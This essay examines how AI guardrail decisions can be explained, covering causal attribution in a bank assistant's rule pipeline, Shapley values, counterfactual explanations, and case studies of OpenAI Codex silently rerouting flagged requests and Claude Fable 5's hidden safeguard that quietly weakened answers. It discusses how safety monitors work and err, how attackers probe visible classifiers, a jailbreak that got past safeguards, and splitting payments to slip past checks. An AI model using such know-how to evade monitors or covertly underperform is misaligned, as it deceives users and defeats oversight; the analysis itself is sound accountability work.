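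The researchers decided in advance what "switched off" means for each component: a judge abstains, a gate passes everything, and a rule never fires. The bank would also have to decide this in advance. If its software blocked any payment that lacked a fraud score, removing the score to switch off rule 4 would still leave the payment blocked, and rule 4 would appear to have no effect.

A configuration error, which made the server cut off long prompts, also affected which stage appeared to deserve credit. In the first runs, the judge flagged none of the hardest cases, so the fixed rule got all the credit for those. When Chaughule and colleagues reran the cases with a short limit on prompt length, the judge gave no verdict in 70% of them, while with a longer limit it gave one every time. A log should therefore record whether a stage passed a request or failed to answer.

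In the same experiments, the methods disagreed about a rule the researchers added, which could clear a flag if every linked wallet looked safe. In eight combinations of case and model, the gate had already rejected every flag, so the new rule had none to clear. It still received a Shapley value of −1/6, because the average includes combinations without the gate. Under actual causation, it received zero. Chaughule and colleagues consider both answers correct, since the Shapley value measures what a component contributes across configurations and actual causation measures what it did in a particular case. A bank would need the Shapley value when deciding which rules to keep and actual causation when answering a complaint.

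Their logs also stored the gate's result only when it fired, so they calculated a degree of responsibility under every value consistent with the record and reported the range. A component's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other components that have to change before that component makes the difference to the verdict. For the bank, rule 1's responsibility is 1 if rule 4 would have passed the request and 1/2 if rule 4 would have blocked it. The log can't narrow that range because it doesn't contain the fraud score.

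*AUDITA* (2026), a proposed auditing system for groups of AI agents, notes that degrees of responsibility need not add up to one. In the bank's case, rule 1 has 1/2 and rule 4 has zero, so rule 1's 1/2 is not a half share. *AUDITA* removes preempted candidates before it tests any counterfactual, so it would discard rule 4. That is sensible for assigning blame, but before trying again the customer needs to know that rule 4 would have blocked the request if rule 1 had not.

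A more useful way to find what to change is to search for the smallest set of faults whose joint repair removes the loss. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) tested this on simulated agents that resolve problem payments while messages between the financial systems arrive late or not at all, with known causes of loss planted in the simulation. In 70 episodes, either of two faults was enough to cause the loss. The search identified the cause in all 70, as did Shapley values, while repairing one fault at a time identified it in none. The agents were fixed procedures without any language model, so they could be rerun exactly, which makes every method that depends on exact reruns look better than it would with a language model.

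For the bank assistant, the search for a smallest set returns rules 1 and 4. With 20 rules, testing each rule and each pair takes 210 runs, while testing every combination takes more than a million. The largest set that Sharma found contained only two faults, but a pipeline with many overlapping rules could need larger sets.

Sharma's results also show that an analysis can identify the wrong cause when it leaves out the real one. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns individual steps of an AI agent to find the one responsible for a failure. Sharma built a simplified baseline that could likewise change only the agent's steps. It had no variable for a lost message, so it attributed the losses to the agent in every episode where the infrastructure was at fault, a total of $114,383.40. An analysis of the bank's log would similarly identify the email as the cause, because the log has no entry for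 fraud.

Exact Shapley values are practical to compute for a handful of stages. *Hierarchical Channel Stacking* (2026) needs only eight combinations to divide an image detector's verdict among three groups of features. But *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) notes that the amount of computation grows exponentially. A stage that runs on a language model also needs several runs per case because its answers vary. Chaughule and colleagues sampled their judge five times per case.

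### When different companies own the stages

If the bank buys its fraud score from another company, it can report that the score was 0.74 but not what made it high. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) describes a method that lets each company explain its own part of the decision while keeping its model private.

The last company in the chain first divides credit for its model's result among that model's inputs, some of which are scores from other companies. It tells each of those companies how much credit its score received. Each company then divides that credit among its own inputs, in proportion to how much each input moved the score away from a baseline, and sends the breakdown back.

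Suppose the fraud score is 0.74 for this payment and 0.24 for a comparison payment (these numbers are also invented). Of the 0.50 difference, the new payee accounts for 0.30 and the amount for 0.20. If the bank's model gives the fraud score a credit of 0.40, the fraud company multiplies its two figures by 0.40/0.50, which gives the new payee 0.24 and the amount 0.16. Chen and colleagues repeat this for many comparison cases and average the results.

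They tested the method on data about applicants for home equity credit. They divided the data among a simulated fraud-scoring company, credit-scoring company and bank, and explained 1,000 decisions. Explaining the bank's model alone showed only that the fraud and credit scores were extremely important, which would not help an applicant much. Tracing the scores back through the two companies' models showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on how recently the applicant had missed payments.

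To check the explanations, the researchers hid the five of 22 inputs ranked most important and measured the effect on the final prediction. Their method was about as good as the best methods that require access to every model, and several orders of magnitude faster. The method is approximate, and Chen and colleagues suggest exact methods or simpler models for high-stakes decisions where these are feasible.

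The companies also have to cooperate and use the same comparison cases, because the choice of cases affects which factors look important. In another experiment, on predicted mortality, comparing a 74-year-old man with the general population made age and sex look important. Comparing him with other older men made sex irrelevant and physical activity much more important. Similarly, a £4,000 payment could look large compared with all payments but ordinary compared with payments to builders.

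Chen and colleagues' chain passes every score to a final model, but the bank's pipeline can stop before it requests a score. In the constructed case, the bank never requested a score from the fraud company, so the company would have nothing to explain.

### What to tell the customer

The customer wants to know what would have worked, and a counterfactual explanation can tell them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define it as a statement that a score resulted from certain variables having certain values, and of what the score would have been if those variables had had other values "and all other variables had remained constant". In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough.

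Such a statement is appealing because an applicant can use it without understanding the model. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. An applicant who really earned £45,000 would see at once that the lender had the wrong figure.

For the blocked payment, a valid explanation is: "The payment would have gone through if there had been no pasted email and the amount had been £2,500, with everything else unchanged." Here, "everything else" has to mean the other facts of the request, such as the payee and the device. If the bank also kept the fraud score at 0.74, lowering the amount could never help the payment go through.

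Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats variables as independent. They defend this partly by arguing that accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to the public. This is a fair defence when the variables are facts about someone's life, such as age and body mass index. It is weaker for a pipeline, where software computes the fraud score from the amount and the operator can rerun that software.

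*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) shows that the problem goes beyond software. A loan applicant who takes a better-paid job to raise their income also resets their length of employment, and may still not qualify. The paper also notes that these explanations assume a model that stays the same over time and has only two outcomes. The bank has three verdicts, so it must decide whether the customer is asking how to avoid a block or how to get the payment through without approval. If the bank retrains the fraud model, its earlier advice may no longer work.

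There is also more than one valid answer. Removing the email and paying £2,500 would work, and so would removing the email and using a verified device. Wachter and colleagues prefer the smallest change, but someone has to decide whether paying £1,500 less is a smaller change than switching to a verified device. To compare changes, they scale each variable by how much it varies in the data. Barocas and colleagues object that such data can't show how hard a change is for a particular person. Learning that a £2,500 payment would have been accepted is little help to a customer who owes a builder £4,000, and no customer can make a new payee an established one the same day.

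Offering several options helps, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, but the bank still chooses which ones to mention. A bank that wants more customers to register their devices has a reason to put that option first. Barocas and colleagues see a dilemma, because giving people more options makes an explanation more useful but gradually reveals the model.

That disclosure can defeat the purpose of a guardrail. Someone who learns that £2,500 would have passed can send £2,500 today and £1,500 tomorrow. Barocas and colleagues call this gaming, meaning that a person changes the measured value without doing what the decision-maker had in mind. If a fraudster wrote the pasted email, even an honest customer might follow the bank's instructions precisely and lose the money in two instalments.

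An auditor can still have the full table of alternatives, as with the classifier's scores. The bank could tell the customer that more than one check would stop this payment, that removing the email will not be enough, and that a member of staff can review it. This message reveals no threshold and prevents a pointless second attempt, although the law may limit what a bank can say about suspected fraud. The bank can truthfully give this message only if it has run rule 4.

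## OpenAI Codex: users discover a model switch in their own logs

The bank's customer knows that the payment didn't go through, but a fallback is easier to miss because the user still gets an answer. Codex writes, edits and runs code in a user's own projects. In February 2026, some of its users chose one OpenAI model and got answers from another.

### The launch and the log entry

On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) presents the rating as a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could automate serious attacks but could not rule it out. The card also discloses that OpenAI would route "some high-risk traffic to a less capable model". OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access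 for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, warns only that the safeguards might affect developers while the company calibrated its classifiers.

A week later, a Pro subscriber noticed that Codex had become much slower during the afternoon and that its answers felt different. They turned on detailed logging and found an entry from 20:41 UTC on 12 February whose model field was `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. They posted it on the forum Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The entry also had the status "completed" and the error "null", so nothing in it suggested that a guardrail had acted.

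OpenAI acknowledged that it had wrongly flagged some users. People discussing the case attributed this to a bug that the company had since fixed, but the dates don't fit a single bug and a single fix very well. The subscriber suspected that an OpenAI employee's post on X explained the switch, but the ID in the post's URL dates it to just after midnight UTC on 11 February, almost two days before the log entry. Someone in the same thread also wrote that the switch was "back today" although they had already verified their identity.

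The promise of notices appears in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, where a user pasted a statement that seems to come from the company: "We plan to add notifications in all of our Codex surfaces". The missing notice therefore looks like an omission, unlike the safeguards that Anthropic deliberately hid in Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's system card, help articles and developer pages don't give the number of affected users. Counting complaints wouldn't give it either, because users who didn't check the model field had no firm evidence of a switch.

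Users guessed at explanations. One forum member thought that OpenAI was testing different models on its customers. In another thread, *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a user wrote that the model now required government identification. But according to the system card, logged-in users had access by default, and only those who frequently did high-risk security work had to verify their identity. Slow answers were weak evidence of a model switch, because on launch day a user had found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and suspected heavy load.

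### Four layers and the signs they leave

OpenAI first trains the model itself to help with ordinary security work and to refuse harmful actions such as stealing credentials. For risky requests in between, the model gives what help it can and leaves out the dangerous details.

A monitor outside the model checks prompts, answers and the agent's use of tools in two stages. A fast classifier detects whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second, reasoning model assigns it to a category. "Low-risk dual use" covers legitimate or educational work that an attacker could misuse, "high-risk dual use" covers work such as complex exploitation techniques, and "harmful action" covers content such as working malware. OpenAI uses the result to reroute some requests and to look for serious attackers.

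The results also feed a third layer, which tracks each account over time. OpenAI can warn the user, restrict the account or ban it. The fourth layer is identity verification through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets approved users keep the advanced capabilities for defensive work.

Because the monitor assigns a category, OpenAI could tell a user that a request counted as high-risk dual use, which is a better reason than Anthropic's two scores allow. But repeated flags can complicate the explanation, because they can lead OpenAI to reroute every request from an account, according to the blogger Vaughan's summary of its documentation in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*. Someone who worked on login code last week could then get GPT-5.2 today when changing the colour of a button, and rewording the request wouldn't help.

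| What the user sees | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal in the text of the answer | A model declined | Whether the chosen model or the fallback model declined |
| GPT-5.2 in the model field | Another model answered | Whether this request or the account's history caused the switch |
| A notice of "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" | The monitor has flagged the account's conversations repeatedly | Which conversations, and whether the flags were right |
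| The error code `cyber_policy` | A safeguard in the API (the interface for other companies' software) stopped the request | For some customers, whether it stopped one request or suspended access |
| Slower answers | Nothing on their own | Heavy load, an extra check or another model |

Vaughan suggests confirming a switch by sending Codex a trivial command and reading the model field. The result also helps to separate two of the layers. If even `echo test` comes back from GPT-5.2, OpenAI has probably restricted the whole account. If it comes back from the chosen model, the likelier cause is something in the earlier request or conversation. Users can run this counterfactual test without access to the classifier.

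Finding out why the monitor flagged a particular conversation is much harder. Vaughan calls the classifier "pattern-based" and lists likely triggers, including cookie and login code. But the system card describes a second stage that reasons about content, so such lists are guesses drawn from users' bad experiences. In April, OpenAI's staff replied to a user flagged during routine interface work by thanking them for helping to tune the classifier, which didn't tell the user what had happened. In August, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) still described false positives as a current problem.

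OpenAI had expected the monitor to make mistakes. On a set of difficult test cases, the second stage caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have flagged. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, was 37.1% for prompts and 24.1% for the model's answers. About 63 of every 100 flagged prompts therefore belonged to neither of the two serious categories. OpenAI built the test from borderline cases and from jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so these figures don't measure how often the monitor wrongly flagged ordinary programmers. They do show that a false positive need not be a bug. A user who got GPT-5.2 in February couldn't tell whether the software had malfunctioned or had worked as OpenAI intended.

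### The API rules now

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models get an explicit error instead of an unannounced model switch. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, which now include GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. When suspicious activity passes unpublished thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access, and requests then return a `cyber_policy` error.

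A single end user can cause this for a whole company. To prevent it, a company can attach a `safety_identifier`, a stable code for the end user, to each request. OpenAI may then suspend only that person, after human review and warnings. The page mentions review and warnings for suspending an individual, but not for suspending an entire organisation. OpenAI recommends using a scrambled version of an email address or internal ID as the code, so that the company can identify the person but OpenAI can't.

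A customer who thinks the suspension is wrong can ask support to restore access "before the 7-day period ends", but the page doesn't define when that period begins. This period, after which access returns, is easy to confuse with the seven days before access ends in OpenAI's general safety checks for GPT-5. Under those checks, a customer first gets errors and a warning email, then loses access if the suspicious requests continue past a limit, usually a week. The checks can also block an individual identifier completely, currently for suspicious work in biology or chemistry, and OpenAI has no way to unblock it.

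Users can lose access even when OpenAI doesn't suspect an attack. The access programme, now called Daybreak, requires individual members to keep a physical security key registered, and they can lose approval if they remove it. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access after correcting an error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply. Support can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks.

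### What deleting the data does to an explanation

Some business customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. For other API customers, OpenAI keeps this text and the classifiers' results in abuse logs for up to 30 days, so staff can review a suspicious series of requests before deciding what to do. Staff can't do this under zero data retention, which is probably why OpenAI adds checks that can stop each request as it arrives.

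These customers get the same `cyber_policy` code whether a classifier stopped one request or flags have passed the threshold for a suspension. Here too, a harmless test request would usually distinguish the two cases.

Until recently, the checks for these customers judged each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some harmful intentions only become clear over several interactions, and that the wider context also helps identify legitimate work. Separate checks could therefore miss an attack divided into innocent-looking steps, or wrongly flag a security tester whose earlier requests had made the purpose clear.

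Deletion also leaves neither side with all the evidence. Suppose OpenAI suspends a customer after five flags (an invented number). OpenAI can know how many flags there were and what kind of activity each concerned, but its staff can't reread the requests to check whether the classifier was right. The customer may have kept the text but can't run the classifier. It could resend the requests as a rough test, but OpenAI may have changed the classifier since, and the attempt might count as new suspicious activity. If the customer deleted its copies too, nobody can establish whether the suspension was justified.

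In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a partial solution called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, while the text stays in storage that the customer controls or that OpenAI encrypts with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert, investigates using its own records, and can share text with OpenAI for an appeal. A project with zero data retention now needs this arrangement to use GPT-6 Cyber.

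The arrangement preserves the text needed for an explanation and lets the customer decide what OpenAI can see. This is good for privacy, but a customer who was planning an attack has no reason to hand over the evidence, and an auditor estimating error rates would see mainly the cases that customers were willing to share.

Anthropic at first took the opposite approach. It planned to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, which it considered essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). It has since softened the plan for businesses that store the data themselves.

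### Who could establish what

In February, the subscriber with the log could prove which model had answered and when, but not that a cyber classifier was responsible. By April, Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request, so users could learn without opening a log that a safeguard had acted.

In June, OpenAI's help article *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* described a different procedure for its newer models. Codex notified the user that a request needed additional safety checks and offered a faster, less capable model, which the user could decline. The article also explained that a high volume of recent risky requests could trigger checks on everything the account sent, including requests unrelated to security or biology. By late July, the article was about half as long and omitted this explanation. It still advised users to narrow a blocked request,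 so a user whose account history had triggered the check could easily conclude that the current request had caused it.

Warnings about an account can be even less informative. In August, horiyuko157 reported in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email* that they had used Codex only for simple web pages and an editor for them. The user asked which activity had triggered the warning, which policy it had broken and whether a manual review could remove the warning. A reply signed Mark G. suggested that the editor might have resembled misuse, pointed to the appeal form, and said that details of the detection might not be available. The user could therefore win an appeal without learning what to avoid.

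A business customer can establish more if it keeps good records. Codex's session files record a change of model, so even in February a company could have compared the model it requested with the one that answered. With the API, it can now match an error code to a request, a time and an end user. It should also record its access settings, because OpenAI can resolve the same model name to different models depending on the customer's approval, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that a safeguard intervened. Even complete records don't include the monitor's category or the account's number of flags.

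An outside auditor had the system card from the first day. It is quite informative about the design but much less so about wrongly flagged users. OpenAI paid testers to spend 2,151 hours looking for harmful content that the monitor failed to block, and they found 132 confirmed cases. The card describes no comparable search for harmless requests that the monitor flagged. The testers also worked with a version that blocked requests, whereas the complaints in February were about rerouting.

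If OpenAI kept the relevant logs, it could determine how many people the February switch affected without showing an auditor any prompts. It would only have to count the accounts that requested GPT-5.3-Codex and got GPT-5.2, and separate those it rerouted for one request from those it rerouted entirely. To count the false positives, the auditor would need a sample of conversations, and under the ordinary retention rules for API traffic would have to take it within 30 days.

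## Claude Fable 5: from hidden safeguards to stated reasons

The Codex subscriber could prove that another model had answered because its name was in the log. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened answers without changing the model, so this check would not have detected it. After complaints, Anthropic announced within two days that it would make the safeguard visible. Its API responses now include the policy area behind most fallbacks, which was missing from the Codex log.

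### Visible and hidden safeguards at launch

Fable 5 is the public version of a model that Anthropic also offers to vetted organisations as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. In its launch post, Anthropic described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competitor. When one of these classifiers fired, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic had made the classifiers overcautious so that it could release the model sooner. It reported that they fired in less than 5% of sessions.

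Anthropic described a fourth safeguard, against helping to develop frontier language models, only in the model's 319-page system card and not in the launch post. Ready (2026), a software developer, quoted the passage the same day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. In it, Anthropic gave pretraining pipelines and infrastructure for distributed training as examples of restricted work, and wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic could alter the prompt, apply steering vectors (adjustments that push the model's activations in a chosen direction) or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights.

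*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reproduces Anthropic's estimate that this would affect "~0.03% of traffic", concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If traffic means requests, that is about 300 per million.

Auditors could therefore read about the safeguard on launch day, but Anthropic had not disclosed its use in any particular case, so a user who got a poor answer could not find out whether the safeguard was responsible. According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures. A user would have struggled to tell such failures from ordinary mistakes.

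### The complaints and the reversal

Ready trains small models for a travel app and could not tell where ordinary product development ended and "frontier" work began. If Claude gave bad advice about one of those models, the cause might be a mistake by Claude, an unsolvable problem or a hidden restriction. The right response would be to ask again in the first case, give up in the second and use another company's model in the third.

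Other critics objected to more than the secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, an objection that a notice does not address.

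On 10 June, Anthropic told journalists that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Requests that triggered the safeguard would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason, but the restriction stayed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic defended the restriction partly on national security grounds, as it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

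Anthropic rewrote the system card on 11 June and listed the changes in a changelog. An auditor examining an answer from 9 June needs the earlier version, because the current one describes a safeguard that worked differently. Anthropic's statement promised notices only for future requests. Anthropic required all traffic to Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days, so until early July it could probably have identified the affected requests and told the customers.

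### Does a notice help attackers?

Willison reproduces Anthropic's defence of the hidden safeguard, which was that people can probe a visible one, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, with "very few false positives". Mowshowitz explains the reasoning in terms of an "oracle", a source that reliably answers an attacker's question. Someone who wants forbidden help can send many versions of a request, see which ones trigger the notice and keep the ones that don't. To make this harder, the company has to block more requests that resemble the dangerous ones, including more harmless ones.

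This is a good argument when attackers can't judge the answers themselves. It is weaker for frontier model development, where a competent team can measure whether a suggested change speeds up training. Hiding the safeguard would slow such a team down, but might do more harm to a developer like Ready, who has fewer people to check Claude's advice.

Anthropic had tested its visible cyber safeguards against this kind of probing. In one internal evaluation, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a simple offensive task, and restarted or went back a few steps whenever a classifier blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Outside participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

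A jailbreak technique that got past the safeguards still prompted US export controls, and Anthropic temporarily suspended access. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The episode shows that a visible safeguard can fail, but it does not show whether the notices helped anyone defeat it. Testing that would require comparable attacks on a safeguard without notices.

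Anthropic's prices suggest that it takes probing seriously. In June, a refusal that came before any output cost nothing and didn't count towards a customer's rate limits. Anthropic now counts all such refusals towards the limits and charges for those in biology, frontier model development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It made the change to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Users are still notified of refusals, but probing is more expensive, and honest users pay the same rate for false positives. The charge does little to deter probing with short requests, since 10,000 refusals of 412 tokens each, the length in Anthropic's example, would cost about $41 at Fable 5's launch price.

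### Did visibility mean more false positives?

After the reversal, an Anthropic spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Anthropic has given no before-and-after figures for the safeguard on frontier model development, so the size of any increase is unknown. The closest evidence is Anthropic's explanation of why it charges for refusals in three categories. The developer documentation describes these categories as having "low volumes of false positives", while the help pages describe them as having the lowest false positive rates. Volume and rate are different measures, because a classifier that rarely fires can produce few false positives even if most of its refusals are wrong.

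The biology safeguard is a better test because it stayed visible while Anthropic narrowed it. At launch it blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to add detailed exceptions for benign uses, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In August, Anthropic reported that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its testing. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now usually reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back.

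For every 100 earlier fallbacks, there would now be about 15. If the new classifier still catches everything the old one rightly caught, at least 85 of those 100 were requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. But a classifier can also produce fewer fallbacks by missing more harmful requests. Anthropic said the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research but didn't publish how often it misses such requests, so the 85% drop alone doesn't show that it became more accurate.

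The update shows that a visible safeguard need not stay as broad as this one was at launch. It also supports Anthropic's point about time, because the narrower version arrived two months after the model. Hiding a safeguard may therefore help a company launch sooner, which benefits the company commercially as well as its users. Biology and model development are different subjects, though, so a visible safeguard for model development might still need to be broader than the hidden one was.

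Outsiders can't test the claim that the hidden safeguard had very few false positives. Like the two-stage classifier's flag rate, the 0.03% doesn't measure how many interventions were mistaken, and users could hardly report mistakes they couldn't see. Mowshowitz saw many people on Twitter confidently claim that the true rate was much higher. He thought visibly downgrading ten times as many requests would be less disruptive than having users suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd. This seems right, since a user who gets a notice can at least send the work elsewhere.

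Mowshowitz also defends Anthropic by observing that every AI company trains its models to hold back in ways users can't see. But that training is part of the model everyone gets, and outside testers can measure its effects. The hidden safeguard intervened only on selected requests, so testers could not know which of their results it had affected.

Testers need to know when a safeguard has triggered to interpret benchmark scores. In Anthropic's own evaluation on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic could report that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts had triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8, which probably explains much of the difference. Another benchmark, FrontierSWE, consists of long engineering tasks that include designing new training optimisers, which could plausibly have triggered the hidden safeguard. A tester running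 it on launch day might then have measured a mixture of full and weakened answers, with no way to separate them.

### The verdict, field by field

A company that builds on Claude through the API gets the verdict in a structured form that its software can read and store. These are the main fields in Anthropic's current documentation:

| Field | Contents | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| `stop_reason` | `refusal` if a classifier declined and no other model answered, or another value such as `end_turn` | Whether the response ended in a classifier's refusal |
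| `stop_details` | A policy category and a short explanation, either of which can be null | The area of policy behind a refusal |
| `model` | The model that produced the returned message | Which model answered |
| `fallback` block | The model that declined, the model that took over, and the category of the refusal | Where the handover occurred and in which policy area |
| `usage.iterations` | One entry for each attempt, with the model and its token counts | Which models ran and how much each wrote |

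The five named categories are `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm`, `reasoning_extraction` and `general_harms`, which covers the rest of the usage policy. Software should store the category and not rely on the explanation, because Anthropic warns that the explanation's wording can change.

In the documentation's example, Fable 5 declines a request under `cyber` before writing anything, and Opus 4.8 answers with 264 tokens. The response's `stop_reason` is `end_turn` and its `stop_details` is null, just as they would be after an ordinary answer, so a developer who records only those two fields will miss the fallback. Standard error monitoring will also miss refusals, because the API returns HTTP 200 (success) for both refusals and answers.

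Token counts help distinguish refusals triggered by Fable 5's input from those that came after it had begun to answer. In a non-streaming request, where the whole response arrives at once, the API removes the unfinished text, so the `fallback` block looks the same in both cases. Only Fable 5's output token count in `usage.iterations` distinguishes them.

### Which gaps Anthropic has closed

Anthropic's first guide for developers, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, described several cases in which part of the record was missing. The documentation changed within a week and has changed again since:

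| Case | Guide of 9 June | Documentation of 16 June | Documentation in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of a refusal | `stop_details` could be null | Category and explanation could be null | `stop_details` always present, but both inner fields can be null |
| Another model answers after a refusal | Block names both models | Block names both models | Block also gives the category, if there is one |
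| A later turn goes straight to the fallback model | No `fallback` block | No `fallback` block | No `fallback` block |
| A streamed request switches model before any output | No event in the stream | `fallback` block comes first | `fallback` block comes first |

A stream delivers an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. According to the June guide, a switch before the first piece was "invisible" in the stream, although the final usage record still showed it. The `fallback` block now arrives before the text, so an app can tell the user about the switch before showing the answer. If the switch comes partway through, the stream's opening message still identifies Fable 5, the model originally requested, so an app that reads only that message will attribute the whole answer to Fable 5.

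The category in the `fallback` block is the more useful addition. Under the format Anthropic documented in June, a successful fallback showed that Fable 5 had declined but not under which policy, so developers could get the category only when the user got no answer. The category can still be null, which Anthropic describes as normal and permanent.

The gap for later turns remains, and the documentation now describes it as applying to streamed requests too. After a fallback, the API stores for about an hour which model served the conversation, and sends later requests with fallbacks enabled directly to that model. This saves customers from paying for refusals that would probably recur. Fable 5 doesn't run on these turns, so it can't decline them, and the API adds no `fallback` block.

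Suppose a user's second message triggers the biology classifier and the fifth asks for a shorter title. Opus answers the fifth message because the second triggered the classifier, but the response doesn't include a reason. A developer can still detect the switch from the `model` field and from `usage.iterations`, which has an entry for Opus and none for Fable 5. To find which category was triggered, the developer has to keep the response to the second message and link it to the response to the fifth. An auditor who replays the fifth message the next day may get an answer from Fable 5, because the API will no longer have the routing decision.

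A refusal can also depend on whether the fallback model is available. If that model is overloaded or the customer has reached its rate limit, the API skips the second attempt and returns Fable 5's refusal. The field `recommended_model` then normally names a model to try directly. In these cases the refusal has two causes, the classifier's decision and the unavailable fallback. An explanation that gives only the policy category omits the second cause, and the user might do better to retry later on the recommended model than to rewrite the request.

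Anthropic also controls the combination rule under the API's default setting. It chooses a fallback according to the model and category, and it can change its recommendations. The API's model listings don't include this routing for each model. A customer that needs a stable rule can name up to three fallback models in a fixed order. The customer should store this list with the response, since the response shows which models ran but not which others were available.

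### Rules for the newest models

Anthropic now varies the safeguards by model, so the same question can get a different verdict depending on where a user starts. In Claude's own apps, the main rules are:

| Model chosen | Offensive cybersecurity | Restricted biology | Frontier model development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Not specified on the product page |
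| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback for biology | No fallback for this area |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |

The November product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology but doesn't mention one for frontier model development. The newest model may still have that safeguard, since the June launch post also left it out and readers had to find it in the system card. The developer documentation did not yet list Fable 5.2 in late November, although the product page directs API customers to the same fallback system.

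According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the system blocks attempts to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5 and 5.5 rather than triggering a fallback. Users can still ask Claude to explain an answer.

For now, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without Anthropic's usual 30-day data retention, so they need to keep the text themselves in case they dispute a fallback.

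### What users learn now

In Claude's own apps, users get a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the response names the model that answered. The model picker then stays on that model for the rest of the conversation unless users change it back. If they turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model. This gives users a choice that Codex users didn't have in February.

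The notice is guaranteed only in Anthropic's own products. A company that builds an app on the API has to enable fallbacks itself, and its users will learn about a switch only if the app displays the relevant fields. For example, a bank's customer could get an answer from Opus 4.8 under the name of the bank's assistant, with no sign that a classifier had acted. The customer would have to know to ask the bank, which would have the evidence.

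Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. Text that a user didn't write, and may never have seen, can therefore trigger a fallback. The documented API fields don't identify which file or search result was responsible. The article suggests editing the previous message, which Anthropic says "often helps", but this may do nothing if the trigger was in an attached file.

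The user could look for the cause by removing one source at a time and trying again in new conversations. Like removing the email from the bank's payment request, this counterfactual test would miss the cause if two sources were each enough to trigger the refusal. It would also resemble probing, and each biology refusal would cost money.

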